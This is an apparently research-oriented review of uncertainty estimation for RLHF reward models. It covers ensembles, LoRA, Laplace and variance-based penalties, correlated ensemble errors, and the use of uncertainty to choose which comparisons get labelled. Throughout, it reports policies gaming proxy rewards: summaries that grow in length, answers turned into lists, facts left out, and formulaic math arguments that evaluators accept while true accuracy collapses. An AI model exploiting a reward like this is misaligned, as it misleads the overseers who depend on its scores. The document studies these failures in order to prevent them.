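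In best-of-n sampling with n of 50, 100 and 200, ensembles of complete models, LoRA adapters and linear heads all beat a single reward model, though the linear heads gained the least. The researchers could not run the ensemble of complete models with PPO because it required holding several large reward models in memory at once. Of the methods they ran with PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best. It scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups, while the linear heads scored 4.20. The error margins were 0.12 and 0.10, so chance could explain the difference.

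The LoRA ensemble's lead may come from its training order rather than from greater diversity. Its adapters were trained last, on human preferences alone, after a first stage on a noisier dataset. This could improve the fit to human preferences even if the adapters all learned the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues used the plain mean for their main results. They also tried penalizing uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and found similar performance. But best-of-n with n = 200 reaches a KL of only 4.3, which may be too little optimization for the penalty to matter.

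*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that an ensemble of three linear heads limited over-optimization about as well as an ensemble of three complete reward models. The proxies and language model had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and 25% of the training labels were noisy. PPO ran for 15 epochs to provoke over-optimization. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, but with either ensemble it stayed high. Averaged over three seeds, the two ensembles ended with similar gold scores.

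Both groups trained the shared backbone rather than freezing it, so that choice cannot explain the conflict.

The two studies also made different comparisons, so both results could be correct. Zhang and colleagues compared linear heads with complete models only in best-of-n sampling, while Ahmed and colleagues did so only with PPO.

The rule for combining scores offers a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the mean, and the mean of several linear heads is itself a linear head:

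(1/k) × Σ (w_i · z) = w̄ · z

where z is the embedding, w_i is the weights of head i and w̄ is their average. Their linear-head ensemble was therefore mathematically one ordinary reward model, so a small gain is what one would expect. Ahmed and colleagues used the lowest score. The lowest of several linear scores is not a linear function, so it can penalize responses in a way that no single linear head can.

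This works only if the heads differ, and linear heads trained to completion on the same data with the same penalty on large weights end up identical. Ahmed and colleagues trained the multi-head model for only one epoch, which may have preserved some of the random starting differences.

The multi-head model's short training also makes the result harder to interpret. The complete models trained for three epochs, and they failed to prevent over-optimization when trained for only one. Ahmed and colleagues also list three epochs as the standard setting for reward models, so the single reward model probably trained for longer than the multi-head model too. Training a single head for one epoch would show how much of the benefit came from having three heads. The study also has no PPO run on the plain mean, so its results cannot separate the effect of averaging from the effect of taking the lowest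 score.

The ensemble of complete models may also have been at a disadvantage. Ahmed and colleagues limited it to three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four. The result therefore supports linear heads as a low-compute option when the developer uses the lowest score, but it does not establish that they generally match a full ensemble.

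### LoRA ensembles with a diversity term

Zhai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is weakest for some of the responses that should be penalized most. When the policy generates a poor response to which it assigns low probability, the log-ratio in the penalty can be small or negative. For example, if the policy gives the response half the probability that the starting model did, the log-ratio is −0.69, so the penalty raises the reward. An uncertainty penalty depends on the reward model instead of these two probabilities, so it can still be large.

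They tested the idea on two tasks, Reddit summaries and dialogue, of which only the first is a standard gold-model test. For the summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the data, and the proxy was an ensemble of five LoRA adapters on a model of about 350 million parameters. For dialogue, the proxy had 7 billion parameters and learned from human labels. The researchers chose a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge for dialogue because it had been trained on more data, though it was smaller than the proxy.

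On the summaries, a policy trained on the ensemble's plain mean clearly over-optimized. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean prevented this across four seeds. The penalized policy had a lower proxy score but a higher gold score. Because the plain mean serves as a control, this is good evidence that penalizing disagreement can help in reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may also keep the policy away from good but unfamiliar responses.

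There is less evidence for their diversity term, which pushes the adapters' weights apart. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose steeply as the policy's KL went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the over-optimized ones that appeared at KLs between about 50 and 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout. But Zhai and colleagues do not report the gold score of a policy penalized with the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty, so the diversity term's effect on the gold score is unknown.

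Their calibration errors do not help settle this. The values all lie between 0.480 and 0.515, although a reward model that is right 70% of the time and always predicts 50% would normally have a calibration error of 0.20. The values are high at least partly because of how they are calculated. Zhai and colleagues rescale each model's score differences so that the largest one in the test set becomes 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. One outlier can therefore change the calibration error of the whole model. If the largest original difference is 10, a typical difference of 1 becomes 0.46 and the predicted probability is 61%. That probability drops to 56% if one extreme pair has a difference of 20.

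The calibration error also depends on how pairs are grouped into bins. The printed formulas subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, and pairs with similar differences share a bin. If these differences keep their sign, almost every bin contains only right predictions or only wrong ones, so its accuracy is 100% or 0%. When the predicted probabilities are close to 50%, the gap between probability and accuracy in every such bin is close to 0.5, however good the model is. The slightly lower calibration error with the diversity term on Llama 2 is therefore almost no evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

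### Laplace-LoRA, an ensemble and both together

A Laplace approximation makes the effect of an uncertainty penalty easier to isolate. It is centred on the trained weights, so the average score is the trained model's score. Comparing best-of-n sampling with and without the penalty therefore tests the uncertainty estimates separately from any benefit of averaging.

Yang and colleagues ran this comparison with a setup close to Coste and colleagues'. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and a 70-million-parameter proxy fine-tuned with LoRA. They drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score of the unpenalized proxy began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation brought considerable gains, which Yang and colleagues show in charts but do not report as numbers.

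The variance penalty did slightly better than the standard deviation penalty, especially at low KL. This may be because all the responses in a best-of-n set answer the same prompt, and uncertainty they share weakens a standard deviation penalty but not a variance penalty.

An ensemble's plain mean also clearly beat the single reward model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. The combined method averages the members' scores and calculates the variance of that average as

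(1/k²) × Σ v_i

where v_i is the Laplace variance of member i's score. The formula assumes that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have a variance of 0.5, it gives 0.1, but if they all made the same errors the correct value would still be 0.5. Tuning the strength of the penalty can compensate for this only when the shared part is similar for all responses.

The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members. A response that five members score at 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 3.2 gets the same penalty as one they all score at 1.2, provided the Laplace variances are the same. Yang and colleagues do not test an ensemble penalized by its own disagreement, so their charts do not show which kind of uncertainty works better. Their conclusion mentions a benefit in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

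### Using variance to limit how far the policy moves

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance σ² of an ensemble's scores to set the strength of the KL penalty for each response:

R = r − σ² × log(π/π_start)

The best policy for a penalty of this kind is proportional to

π_start × e^(r/(βσ²))

where β is a constant. Suppose β is 1 and two responses both have a reward of 2. If the first has a variance of 1, its probability is multiplied by 7.4. If the second has a variance of 4, its probability is multiplied by only 1.6. (Both figures are before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.) An ordinary variance penalty can push an uncertain response below its starting probability, but this method keeps it close to where it started.

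A drawback is that the result depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward changes the two exponents from 2 and 0.5 to 12 and 3. The policy then favours the more certain response far more strongly, although the preferences have not changed.

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten 2-billion-parameter reward models and used their mean score to train GPT-2, a small language model, with PPO. They scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had not labeled the training data. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-based penalty, far more than the other studies did.

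| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward from the larger model | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of that reward across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies no better than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average reward could easily be due to chance, but the variance-aware policies were much more consistent. Both groups used the ensemble's mean score, so averaging does not explain the greater consistency.

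The overall strength of the KL penalty might by itself explain why the policies are more consistent. In the algorithm as printed, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 for every response, while the new one has a weight of σ². If σ² is usually above 1, the new penalty keeps the policies closer to the starting model. A run with a constant weight equal to the average σ² would test this explanation.

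Banerjee and colleagues ran further experiments in which a language model such as Gemini gave each response an interval of scores instead of a single number. They drew the training reward at random from the interval and defined the true reward as the interval's midpoint. The proxy had no systematic errors to exploit, so these runs test robustness to noise and provide little evidence about over-optimization.

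### Penalizing unusual responses

Yu and colleagues consider ensembles too resource-intensive and estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. They train a small network on the language model's typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is low for familiar responses and higher for unusual ones, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward.

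They tested this method with answer keys instead of a gold model. The language model had 3 billion parameters, and n went up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus prediction error | Prediction error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
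| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward and choosing the response with the lowest prediction error worked even better. The reward model made results worse there, so almost anything that reduced its influence might have helped.

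The prediction error measures how unusual a response is for the language model, so it is also not quite epistemic uncertainty about the reward, which depends on how well the reward model's training data cover the response. A kind of answer that the language model rarely writes would get a large penalty even if raters had compared thousands of examples of it.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong, long and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th. A predictor that learned the features more accurately did not help more. The predictors with the lowest training error ended at 78.4% and 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler ones.

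Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the output of a fixed random network, a method from reinforcement learning. With the same penalty weight, this reached 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's features. The study does not show how an ensemble's accuracy would compare, because they did not test one.

### Comparisons that are still missing

All of these groups except Ahmed and colleagues report a run with the same average score and no uncertainty penalty. None reports a penalty of equal strength that is unrelated to the response's own uncertainty. Adding this control to best-of-n sampling would take little extra compute, because the responses and their scores already exist. The experimenter could shuffle the uncertainties among the responses to each prompt and repeat the selection. If the gold score improved as much as it did with the unshuffled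 uncertainties, the penalty would be helping only by weakening the optimization.

None of the studies tests Monte Carlo dropout or an epistemic neural network with separate prior networks, and none compares a Laplace penalty with an ensemble's variance penalty on the same reward models. The closest available comparison is between Yang and colleagues and Coste and colleagues, who used the same gold model and the same maximum n. Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies also come from the 70-million-parameter language model that Yang and colleagues used, with its output layer removed, but only Yang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs with LoRA.

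## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

The members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, and either can give them the same errors. A penalty on disagreement does nothing about an error that every member makes. In the fullest study of this problem, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) varied the pretraining and kept the comparisons fixed. Later work has compared datasets and combined models from different developers.

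### Agreement on familiar responses, disagreement on selected ones

Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's T5 language model at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. Two of the three tasks, Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, used human comparisons. In the third, the reward models judged whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

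The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

Each model also gave inflated scores to the summaries it picked. Going from one summary to the best of 64 raised the picking model's score by 2.21. Scores rose by 1.96 from models with the same pretraining and by 1.68 from models with different pretraining, so comparing models that share a pretraining run reveals only part of the overestimate. Relative to the improvement, the gap was about as large for the smallest models.

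Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings of the policy's responses less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

### How much does different pretraining help?

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them for best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue. The table shows the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting model. "Mean − SD" is the mean of the members' scores minus one standard deviation.

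| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, mean − SD | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
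| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat those whose members differed in fine-tuning in every row. Subtracting the standard deviation beat the plain mean in only 3 of 12 cases, by at most one point, and on dialogue it scored up to 1.9 points lower. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from averaging models with more varied errors, much as it did in the best-of-n experiments with a gold model.

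In reinforcement learning, the type of ensemble sometimes determined whether over-optimization occurred. Eisenstein and colleagues used 770-million-parameter reward models on summaries and cut the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. The score from the larger T5 model fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of an ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning. It rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when the members differed in pretraining. But with the smallest reward models, all three scores fell.

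These figures may be too favourable, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as a second judge for the largest reward models. Its judgments also favoured ensembles over single models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n sampling on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, they showed more over-optimization than the T5 model's judgments did, with win rates that fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. PaLM 2 may have biases of its own, and the study has no human ratings of the final responses.

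### Failures that survived averaging

To see what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues trained one on each member of an ensemble with different pretraining, and another on the ensemble's mean. The reward models had 770 million parameters. Even the policy trained on the mean changed in ways that nobody had asked for:

- In dialogue, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons.
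- Its Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the amount of text they copied from the post doubled too.
- Its news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no dates or ages in it has fewer facts to get wrong.

The human comparisons partly explain this. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't seem unique to T5, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a preference for lists and similar formatting as pervasive in preference models.

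Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members scored these changes as improvements. The evidence for this is weaker for lists. Their share reached about 50% for three of the five members' policies, so the other two members may have rewarded lists less. The ensemble's policy also maximized the plain mean, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty on disagreement would have limited the share of lists.

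### What disagreement cannot measure

Suppose that each member's error on a response is the sum of a part c that all K members share and an independent part of its own, u. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected variance between members = Var(u)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives this split. The table applies it to five members whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

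| Shared part | Error variance of the mean | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.1 |

As the shared part of the members' errors grows, the ensemble's average becomes less accurate while the ensemble looks more certain. Adding members barely helps. With a shared part of 0.9, even a hundred members leave an error variance of 0.901.

No formula for combining the scores can correct an error that every member shares. If every member gives a response 3, the response may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every score may be 2 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside information. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking, but the proof assumes that the members are independent approximations of the true reward. Reward models trained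 on the same biased labels don't meet that assumption.

Shared errors tend to be worst far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model's predicted probability is close to 50%, but underestimate it far from the training examples. For instance, if raters slightly preferred longer summaries, five members might learn that each unit of extra length is worth 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.5 points, and all five would then reward extra length even in summaries much longer than those in the training data.

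| Extra length | Mean advantage | Standard deviation | Mean − SD | Members' probabilities for the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 56% to 68% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 99.3% to nearly 100% |

All the members score longer summaries higher, though by different amounts. At 10 units, their probabilities are almost the same. The standard deviation of their scores grows in proportion to the mean, so subtracting it from the mean still favours the longest summary, as it did with the Laplace approximation. Subtracting more than 2.6 standard deviations would reverse that ranking, but it would also reverse the ranking at 0.5 units, where raters preferred the longer summary.

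### Would another kind of uncertainty notice?

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness, because neither measures distance from the training data, but they did not test this. The suggestion is plausible for dropout with a linear head, because the spread would grow with the score, as in the length example.

Whether epistemic neural networks avoid this problem depends on their design. Fixed random prior networks add uncertainty where there are no comparisons, but almost every comparison between summaries provides some information about the effect of length. A linear head would therefore learn the slope for length precisely and show little uncertainty even at extreme lengths, as it would with a Laplace approximation.

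Distance-aware methods are designed to raise uncertainty directly as inputs get farther from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized Gaussian process, which Xu and colleagues later used to send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. This method could flag a summary twice as long as any in the training data even if every ensemble member scored it highly, provided that the embedding reflects the difference in length. In Xu and colleagues' version, the predicted margin is also a weighted sum of cosines, so it cannot keep growing with length.

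Lists would be harder to catch. About 8% of the training responses were lists, so a list is not unusual. The policy's rate of writing lists changed, but a distance computed for one response at a time does not measure that rate.

There is some evidence that a response's distance from the starting model's responses can reveal over-optimization. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. They measured distance in the reward model's internal features, scaling each direction by how much the starting model's responses normally vary. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers across 4 language models and 15 datasets. But a new and better kind of answer could also lie far from the starting model's responses and be flagged.

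In another experiment, distance from the training data was a misleading guide to uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different values of its constant β. As β rose, the responses moved closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the ensemble became more uncertain about them. This may be due to how distance was measured. If the training data form several clusters, a response can be near the average of the data without resembling any of the examples.

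### Ensembles from different model families

Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. Ensemble members from different developers might vary more, but that depends on where an error comes from.

Some differences between model families persist after training on identical comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) and had them score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and friendship relatively high. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

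Other errors come from the comparisons used for training, and mixing model families offers little protection against them. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from seven base models, using Reddit answers ranked by votes. They then added sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of an answer. The base models had different patterns of preference between such sentences before training, but similar patterns afterwards. On legal questions, a Llama 2 reward model preferred an answer starting with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. When the training data were machine-written dialogues instead, the reward models tended to prefer answers with no added sentence, which is strong evidence that the bias came from the data.

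Studies of language models in other roles suggest that changing family reduces shared error only modestly. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and found that their errors correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Under the equal-correlation formula, five members from the same family would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.67) = 1.4 independent ones, and five from different families to 1.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between families when small models estimated quantities. Using more accurate models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

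Learned judges also appear to make the same mistakes. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, although errors in the reference model could make that figure too low. A second test used five judges from three families to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the judges' mean score selected a correct one for only 10%. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not improve on the mean by more than chance could explain.

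*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for independently trained models. It finds that choosing the answer most of them agree on can beat a process reward model, and attributes this to their less correlated errors. But those models solve the problem themselves, and no policy is trained against them, so their shared mistakes are not exploited.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy against models from four families: Qwen3, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. Each model estimated the probability that a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. This average penalizes disagreement heavily. If three models give 99% and one gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. Even so, accuracy against the answer key eventually collapsed while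 the reward kept rising, because the policy found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons. A search found no study that trained reward models from several families on the same comparisons and tested whether their disagreement exposes the failures Eisenstein and colleagues described.

A small amount of outside information worked better than extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. When they did so for 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

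## Which uncertainty estimates pick the most useful comparisons to label?

Epistemic neural networks have the strongest results so far. In two Google DeepMind experiments with simulated raters, systems that used these networks to choose comparisons needed about a tenth as many labels as a standard baseline. In the larger experiment, part of that reduction came from other changes to training. In a later ETH Zurich study, three established uncertainty rules produced worse training data for a language model than random choice did.

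### Why choosing labels tests epistemic uncertainty

A label is useful only if it changes what the reward model has learned. For example, a model trained on many ratings of wedding toasts and few on inheritance law would learn little from another toast rating, so a rating on inheritance law would be more useful. A method that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should therefore pick more useful comparisons than one that only flags predictions near 50%. The result also depends on the rule used to select comparisons from the uncertainty estimates.

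### How the selection rules differ

Suppose a language model has written four responses to a prompt, and two heads of a reward model score them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The *largest disagreement* rule, also called infomax, picks the pair for which the heads' preference probabilities have the largest variance. In an example with two heads, one gives A a 73% chance of beating B and the other gives it 27%. They give C a 12% and an 88% chance of beating D, a wider gap, so the rule picks C and D for the rater to compare.

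*Double Thompson sampling* draws a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing until a head scores a different response highest. Here it compares A and B. It ignores C and D because neither head scores either one highest, and a developer who only wants the best response doesn't need to know which of those two is worse.

Disagreement can also mean *information gain*, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The gain is 0.37 if two heads predict 90% and 10%, but only 0.0002 if they predict 51% and 49%. Some studies instead count how many heads favour each response, which treats these two cases as equally informative.

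With a Laplace approximation, the developer can calculate the gain from the matrix H. In the earlier example, H had 101 and 2 on its diagonal, so its determinant was 202. Another comparison along the well-covered feature raises the determinant by 1%, to 204, and one along the other feature raises it by 50%, to 303. In general, a comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + u², where u is the uncertainty of the margin, or by 1 + p(1 − p)u² if H includes the comparison weights. Picking the comparison that raises the determinant most is called D-optimal design. For a single comparison without weights, this means picking the one with the largest Laplace uncertainty. For a batch, it also avoids redundancy, because a second comparison along the less-covered feature raises the determinant by only another 33%.

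### Ten heads and a simulated rater

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these ideas with ten anchored heads on embeddings from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 32 prompts, a rule picked two responses per prompt, and a simulated rater chose between them. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It drew each choice at random from its predicted probabilities. The labels were very noisy. If shown the same pair again, the rater would have made the same choice only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to an average aleatoric variance of 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.25.

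To measure progress, the researchers used the trained reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt. The same simulated rater then compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 randomly sampled pairs with about a tenth as many labels. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

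The most informative control is Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single head and chooses responses with some randomness, favouring those with high scores. This is equivalent to adding random noise of the same scale to every score and taking the two highest, so the exploration doesn't depend on which scores are uncertain. Double Thompson sampling did much better even after the researchers tuned the amount of noise, which is good evidence that the spread of the heads' scores carried useful information.

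This evidence is not conclusive, because averaging ten heads may itself improve the choice of responses in the final test, and the paper describes no run in which the ten-head network learned from randomly sampled pairs. Averaging seems to have added little, since the ten heads predicted single comparisons no better than one head did, but it could matter more when picking the highest of 100 scores.

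Only the test of joint predictions measures the heads' uncertainty directly, and the heads had a large advantage on it. Two randomly chosen comparisons usually have little to do with each other, so the researchers repeatedly drew from the same two comparisons and scored the predicted probability of the whole sequence of choices. The result shows that the heads' spread is better than no spread, but not that it is better than another method's.

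### Online training or uncertainty?

Asghari and colleagues scaled the approach up to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, and compared four algorithms. They used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback both to provide the labels and to evaluate the results. The 100 networks that estimate uncertainty increased the parameter count of the reward model under test by well under 5%.

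| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting language model | random |
| Periodic | a language model retrained every 25,600 choices | random |
| Online | the current language model, updated every 64 choices | random 2 of 16 |
| Information-directed | the current language model, updated every 64 choices | the 2 of 16 with the most variance across indices 1 to 100 |

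Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline algorithm's result with 200,000. But part of that tenfold reduction comes from online training and from an "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing partway through.

The last two rows isolate the effect of uncertainty much better. Both algorithms train the language model on the score of a single head, so averaging can't explain a difference between them. The information-directed version uses a head with hidden layers, while the online version uses a linear one, but the researchers found that adding hidden layers did not help the other algorithms. They show the gap between the two versions only in charts, and don't say how many labels were saved by uncertainty alone or in comparison with periodic training.

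They project that the saving would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million labels, which is much less certain. They fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Under this formula, a saving that grows from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one. If that ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

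Two pairs of responses to one prompt suggest that the variance rule avoids paraphrases. The prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The responses in the pair with the least variance gave the same answer in slightly different words, while those in the pair with the most variance gave different answers, positive and neutral. Avoiding paraphrases saves labels, but it may not require epistemic uncertainty. A rule that picked the two responses with the most different embeddings would also avoid paraphrases, but the study does not include such a rule.

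### Rules based on the last layer

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested D-optimal design on the last layer of a reward model. It compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The other rules included picking comparisons with predictions near 50%, picking those with the largest predicted difference in score, and BatchBALD, which looks for the batch whose labels would reveal the most about a Bayesian model's parameters. Two D-optimal rules, one of which also accounts for earlier comparisons, performed best and most consistently.

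D-optimal design uses the same matrix as the Laplace approximation, so its results are evidence that last-layer uncertainty can guide labelling. Shen and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling or an epistemic neural network, so their results can't be ranked against DeepMind's. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new uncertainty rule consistently improved on existing ones in both reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

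In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection gave negligible gains over random choice when training models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO. This prominent negative result is only limited evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because neither step of their selection rule distinguishes a lack of knowledge from ordinary variety. The rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. A prompt for a poem, for example, would score highly on the first step however much data the model had seen.

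### Ensembles against dropout on control tasks

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on simulated control tasks, where the true reward is known. The ensemble had seven complete networks trained from different seeds, and the dropout model applied 30 random masks to its last layer. Each method chose pairs of recorded clips to compare. The clip with the higher true reward was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had no noise. The researchers then used the learned reward to assign rewards to the whole dataset and trained a policy on it.

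They first checked whether the tasks needed a learned reward at all. On 11 of the 17 tasks in their main check, replacing every reward with zero or a constant lost less than 15% of the achievable gain. On one more task, the loss was between 15% and their 20% cut-off.

The table covers the remaining five. A return of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. The figure in brackets is the reward model's accuracy on new pairs after ten rounds of labelling.

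| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 (86.7%) | 93.5 (91.6%) | 88.0 (89.3%) |
| Medium maze | 71.6 (68.6%) | 86.4 (78.3%) | 52.6 (79.5%) |
| Running robot | 96.1 (87.3%) | 113.7 (94.2%) | 84.4 (92.7%) |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 (84.1%) | 89.0 (88.1%) | 86.2 (88.4%) |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 (97.8%) | 105.0 (98.6%) | 48.5 (99.0%) |

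The ensemble produced higher returns than dropout on all five tasks and higher returns than random choice on four. Shin and colleagues write that it beat random choice on all five, but their figures for the traffic task contradict this. Dropout did worse than random choice on four tasks, and on all five when the researchers selected pairs by information gain instead.

Dropout and the ensemble were about equally accurate, however, with dropout slightly ahead on three tasks. Both beat random choice on all five. On the traffic task, random choice produced the least accurate reward model but the best policy. The returns are therefore weak evidence of which method found the more useful comparisons.

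The returns are also unstable, because each is an average of only three runs. Shin and colleagues recalculated them with a statistic that gives most of the weight to the middle run. On the medium maze, the ensemble's lead over random choice shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8. In the kitchen, dropout went from far below random choice to slightly above it. When Shin and colleagues trained the policy with a different algorithm, dropout did better than the ensemble overall.

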